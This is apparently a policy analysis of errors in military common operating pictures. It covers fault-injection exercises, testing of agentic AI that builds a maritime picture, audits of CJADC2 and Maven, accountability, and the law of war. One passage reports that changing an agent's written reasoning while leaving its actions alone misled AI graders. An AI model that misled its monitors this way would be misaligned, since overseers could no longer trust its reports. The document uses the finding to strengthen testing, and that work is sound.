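Fault injection means deliberately introducing a known fault to see how far it spreads and whether anyone detects it. Engineers have long used it on computers that must not fail. In a military exercise, a control team would insert a false or stale item and record what each headquarters did with it. The team would choose the item to suit the safeguard being tested, such as an outdated building record for the expiry dates or a second copy of a drone report for the protection against double counting.

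Suppose 12 headquarters take part. At 9:00 the control team adds a symbol to the shared picture that places a bridging company in a wood it left the day before. Nine headquarters receive the symbol. At 10:30 a lieutenant compares it with new drone video and reports that the wood is empty. By then, staffs have made seven decisions that assume the company is there. An analyst soon deletes the symbol, but the company remains on a printed target list until 15:30.

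| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Headquarters that receive the item | 9 of 12 |
| Time to notice | From insertion to the first report of the error | 1.5 hours |
| Dependent decisions | Decisions that staff would have made differently without the item | 7 |
| Time to full correction | From the first report to the correction of the last copy | 5 hours |

The third measure is the hardest to obtain. Staff may not remember why they chose a road, and an order that mentions the bridging company might have been the same without it. The control team can interview the officers soon afterwards, or give the same problem to another staff without the false entry.

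The average time to notice an error can also mislead, because it leaves out errors that nobody notices. If staffs find 14 of 20 planted errors after an average of 40 minutes, the six they missed do not affect that average. The share found within a fixed period, such as an hour, is a better measure. Even then, finding 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 46 to 88 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One exercise can expose a serious weakness, but it cannot show that a rare error will never get through.

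The team should also insert true items that look odd. Otherwise a staff that rejects everything surprising would score very well, but in a war it would reject the first report of a real attack. Repeating the exercise with separately compiled pictures would show the benefits and drawbacks of sharing one, and would provide measured percentages to replace the invented ones in the example of the five commanders.

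The NORAD alarm of 1979, when simulated missiles appeared on live warning screens, shows the danger of testing with planted errors. The control team therefore needs to run the test on an isolated copy of the network and keep a hidden list of every planted item, so that it can remove them all afterwards, including from any data later used to train a model. People also look harder when they know someone has planted errors. A force could reduce this effect by announcing that errors may appear at some point over several months, but the detection rate will probably still be higher in an exercise than in ordinary work.

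### An AI that maintains a maritime picture

Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing tests can justify in agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may keep a memory. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents and interviewed about a dozen experts. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched an agentic AI project, Agent Network, and promised rigorous testing. The project's agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options.

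They judge command and control by eight criteria. One is information quality, which is the accuracy, completeness and relevance of the picture. Another is shared awareness, which is consistency between successive watches, levels of command and partners. Shared awareness, like commonality in the air-picture measures of 2003, can be perfect when every headquarters has the same wrong entry, so a force has to measure information quality separately. The criteria have no formulas or pass marks, but the 2003 measures could supply some of the formulas for tracks.

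In one of the five scenarios, an AI system serving a group of warships combines data from surface radar, aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied networks into a common operating picture. It decides where the picture has gaps and queries the platforms most likely to fill them. It also carries the picture over from one watch to the next.

A shared picture is hard to test partly because the system chooses its own sources. If it misses a gap in coverage north of an island, it won't request a patrol flight there, and the empty sea on the display will look as if it had been searched. The system's own list of gaps would not reveal the mistake, so the tester needs a separate record of where every ship was. The cause of a bad result is also hard to find. If the tester jams a radar and the system switches to allied reports, the picture may get worse because of the jamming, the allied reports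 or both.

The change of watch causes another problem. The system passes on its observations and inferences without marking which is which. It might infer at midnight that a silent contact is a fishing boat because it came from a fishing port. The officer who takes over at six sees "fishing boat" and cannot tell that nobody has looked at the contact. The system's memory has also changed its behaviour since it passed its tests, but the software version is the same, so no rule requires a new test. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested system but lose the continuity that made it useful. Marking each item as observed or inferred would be an easy improvement.

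Richard and colleagues propose several tests for systems of this kind:

- Testers plant faults in the messages between agents. They can alter a correct message or replay an earlier failure, and use a published list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail to check that they have covered each type.
- Engineers keep a frozen copy of the approved system and feed it a sample of the live data. If its output differs from that of the system in service, the latter has drifted.
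- Testers correct an item and measure whether the correction reaches every summary, shared copy and action based on it while the mission still allows a change.
- Developers claim less. They can support a statement that a system is fit for one role under stated conditions much better than a general promise that it is safe.

They also want test evidence to expire and remaining risks to have a named owner. Using AI models to grade the tests would save work, but in one cited study, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised such graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

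The researchers did not try any of this on a command system. They inferred the weaknesses of current tests from how agents work. They acknowledge that many of the proposed methods come from preprints and that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They also left out the assessment of human supervision, on which armed forces rely heavily. Their reasoning about the maritime picture is convincing, but nobody yet knows how often such errors would occur.

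### What official evaluators have found

In April 2025, GAO's *Defense Command and Control* assessed CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to link its sensors and commands. The Pentagon had requested over $1.4 billion for it that fiscal year. The auditors interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands and found that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress and that the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation. Units that ran useful experiments had not shared the lessons widely, so others might spend time on problems already solved.

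Restrictive classification was among the main obstacles. One database critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain carried a marking that bars all foreigners from seeing it. Such a marking protects sources, but it also keeps allies from correcting the records. Officials did not know of anyone working on this or several other problems, and the leaders of CJADC2 told the auditors that they lacked the authority to solve them. GAO made three recommendations and still listed all of them as open in July 2026.

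The successes in the report concern speed and volume. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The 18th Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation and thought AI could raise this to 5,000. Neither figure measures how many targets were correct. During one deployment, the corps produced 62 software updates in ten months, or about one every five days. Quick updates let a unit repair a fault within a week, but by the end of a month-long test, the version tested would be about six updates old.

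The Pentagon has an office for independent tests under realistic conditions, headed by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on older command software but none devoted to Maven or Next Generation Command and Control. The office sent the Senate two reports on the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders in the Pacific a common operating picture for targeting, but its list of completed work gives only their titles. Across all types of weapons and equipment, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. In some of the others, the system tested differed from the one troops received, which is a particular risk with software that changes every week.

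Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 of the office's civilian posts in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff have more work than they can handle and lack the expertise to oversee some programmes. A fault-injection exercise with a dozen headquarters would need the kind of specialists who are now scarce.

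Security reviews also matter, because an intruder could plant false entries. In September 2025, an internal memorandum by the Army's chief technology officer rated an early version of Next Generation Command and Control a very high security risk. According to press reports, he warned that the Army could not control who saw which data or see what users were doing. Without a record of what users do, nobody can trace which officers relied on a false entry. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems, and Anduril, the main contractor, called the memorandum an outdated snapshot. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) examined how well CJADC2 shares information with allies, but its public notice gives no findings.

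None of these evaluators has published an error rate for the pictures that Maven, Next Generation Command and Control or NATO's version of Maven produce. The only figures for Maven's detections come from journalists and concern older models. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew that a model misses tanks in snow could attack in winter. But the Pentagon could give detailed results to its oversight committees in Congress and publish less sensitive ones, such as how long its staffs take to correct a planted error.

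### Who answers for which error

Several organisations build and run the picture, and each controls only part of it. The table uses Maven as an example and draws on CSIS for most of the roles. The last column is a proposal, because no public document divides responsibility this clearly.

| Party | In Maven | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the source data | Defense Intelligence Agency, for the target records reportedly used at Minab | Accuracy and age of records, and passing on corrections |
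| Model developer | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for vision models, Anthropic for the language model | Tested error rates and known weaknesses |
| Software supplier | Palantir | Links between records, warnings, and logs of who used what |
| Programme office | Chief Digital and AI Office | Whether the parts work together |
| Staff who validate | Analysts at each command | A real check of each label against the evidence they have |
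| Commander | The officer who approves a strike | The decision, and enough time and staff for the checks |

The programme office has the most important role in preventing errors like the one involving the two drones, because each supplier can truthfully say that its own part met the contract. For several years, the Pentagon divided this role between two organisations. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of Maven to move to the Chief Digital and AI Office. A single overseer should make the whole system easier to test, although the office does not own the databases that feed it.

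Contracts need to state which checks the software performs. At Minab, some users reportedly expected Maven to flag old records, while Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. A one-page list of what the software does not check would have taken little effort to write. The buyer must also be able to enforce the contract, which can be harder when it depends on one supplier. Officials from several organisations told GAO that they feared such dependence.

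Blaming the analyst who confirmed a wrong label is often unfair. If a commander gives her one hour to check 1,000 labels, she has 3.6 seconds for each, which is enough time to look at the screen but not to investigate. The commander who set that pace should answer for the result. But if she had half an hour to check one building and did not open the latest image, the fault is mainly hers.

Victims have little chance of holding a supplier to account in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system, but a federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1992 because American law bars such claims over combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Suppliers would argue that they could not afford to build military equipment if every battle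 led to lawsuits. But the bar on claims means that pressure to correct a fault has to come from the military buyer.

### Which rules reach a decision-support picture

The most often cited American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it calls for realistic testing. It applies to weapon systems, including those that select and attack targets without further human action, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode. A map that recommends a building to an officer, who then orders a strike, is generally not such a system, even if he accepts every recommendation. The boundary is less clear when software passes a target straight to a weapon, because the directive also covers weapons that help an operator find and identify targets.

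NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, apply to AI applications in general and therefore to a shared picture used to support decisions. They call for lawful use, clear human responsibility, traceability, testing throughout a system's life, ways to detect and stop unintended behaviour, and efforts to reduce bias. These requirements are sensible, but they are political commitments without error limits or penalties. The European Union's AI Act has penalties, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

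The law of war applies most broadly, because it governs an attack whatever software the attacker used. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt about a normally civilian building, such as a school, to presume that it is civilian.

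What is feasible depends on circumstances such as the time available and the danger to the attacker's own forces, so better software can increase what the law requires. Twenty years ago, comparing 1,000 targets with recent images and public maps might have been impossible in the days before an attack. If a program can now do it overnight, a commander who skips the comparison will find it harder to argue that he did everything feasible. Asking another headquarters that reads the same entry also does not verify a target.

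Courts and investigators generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available to him at the time. This protects an officer who made an honest mistake, and without it few people would accept command. But a false picture can also excuse the officer who relied on it, while the clerk who left the record unchanged years earlier had no part in the attack. The state remains responsible for what its forces do, even when no individual is guilty of a crime. To judge whether the officer acted reasonably in relying on the picture, investigators need to know what his screen showed, how old the data were and which warnings he dismissed. They can find this out only if the system recorded it and the armed force kept the records.
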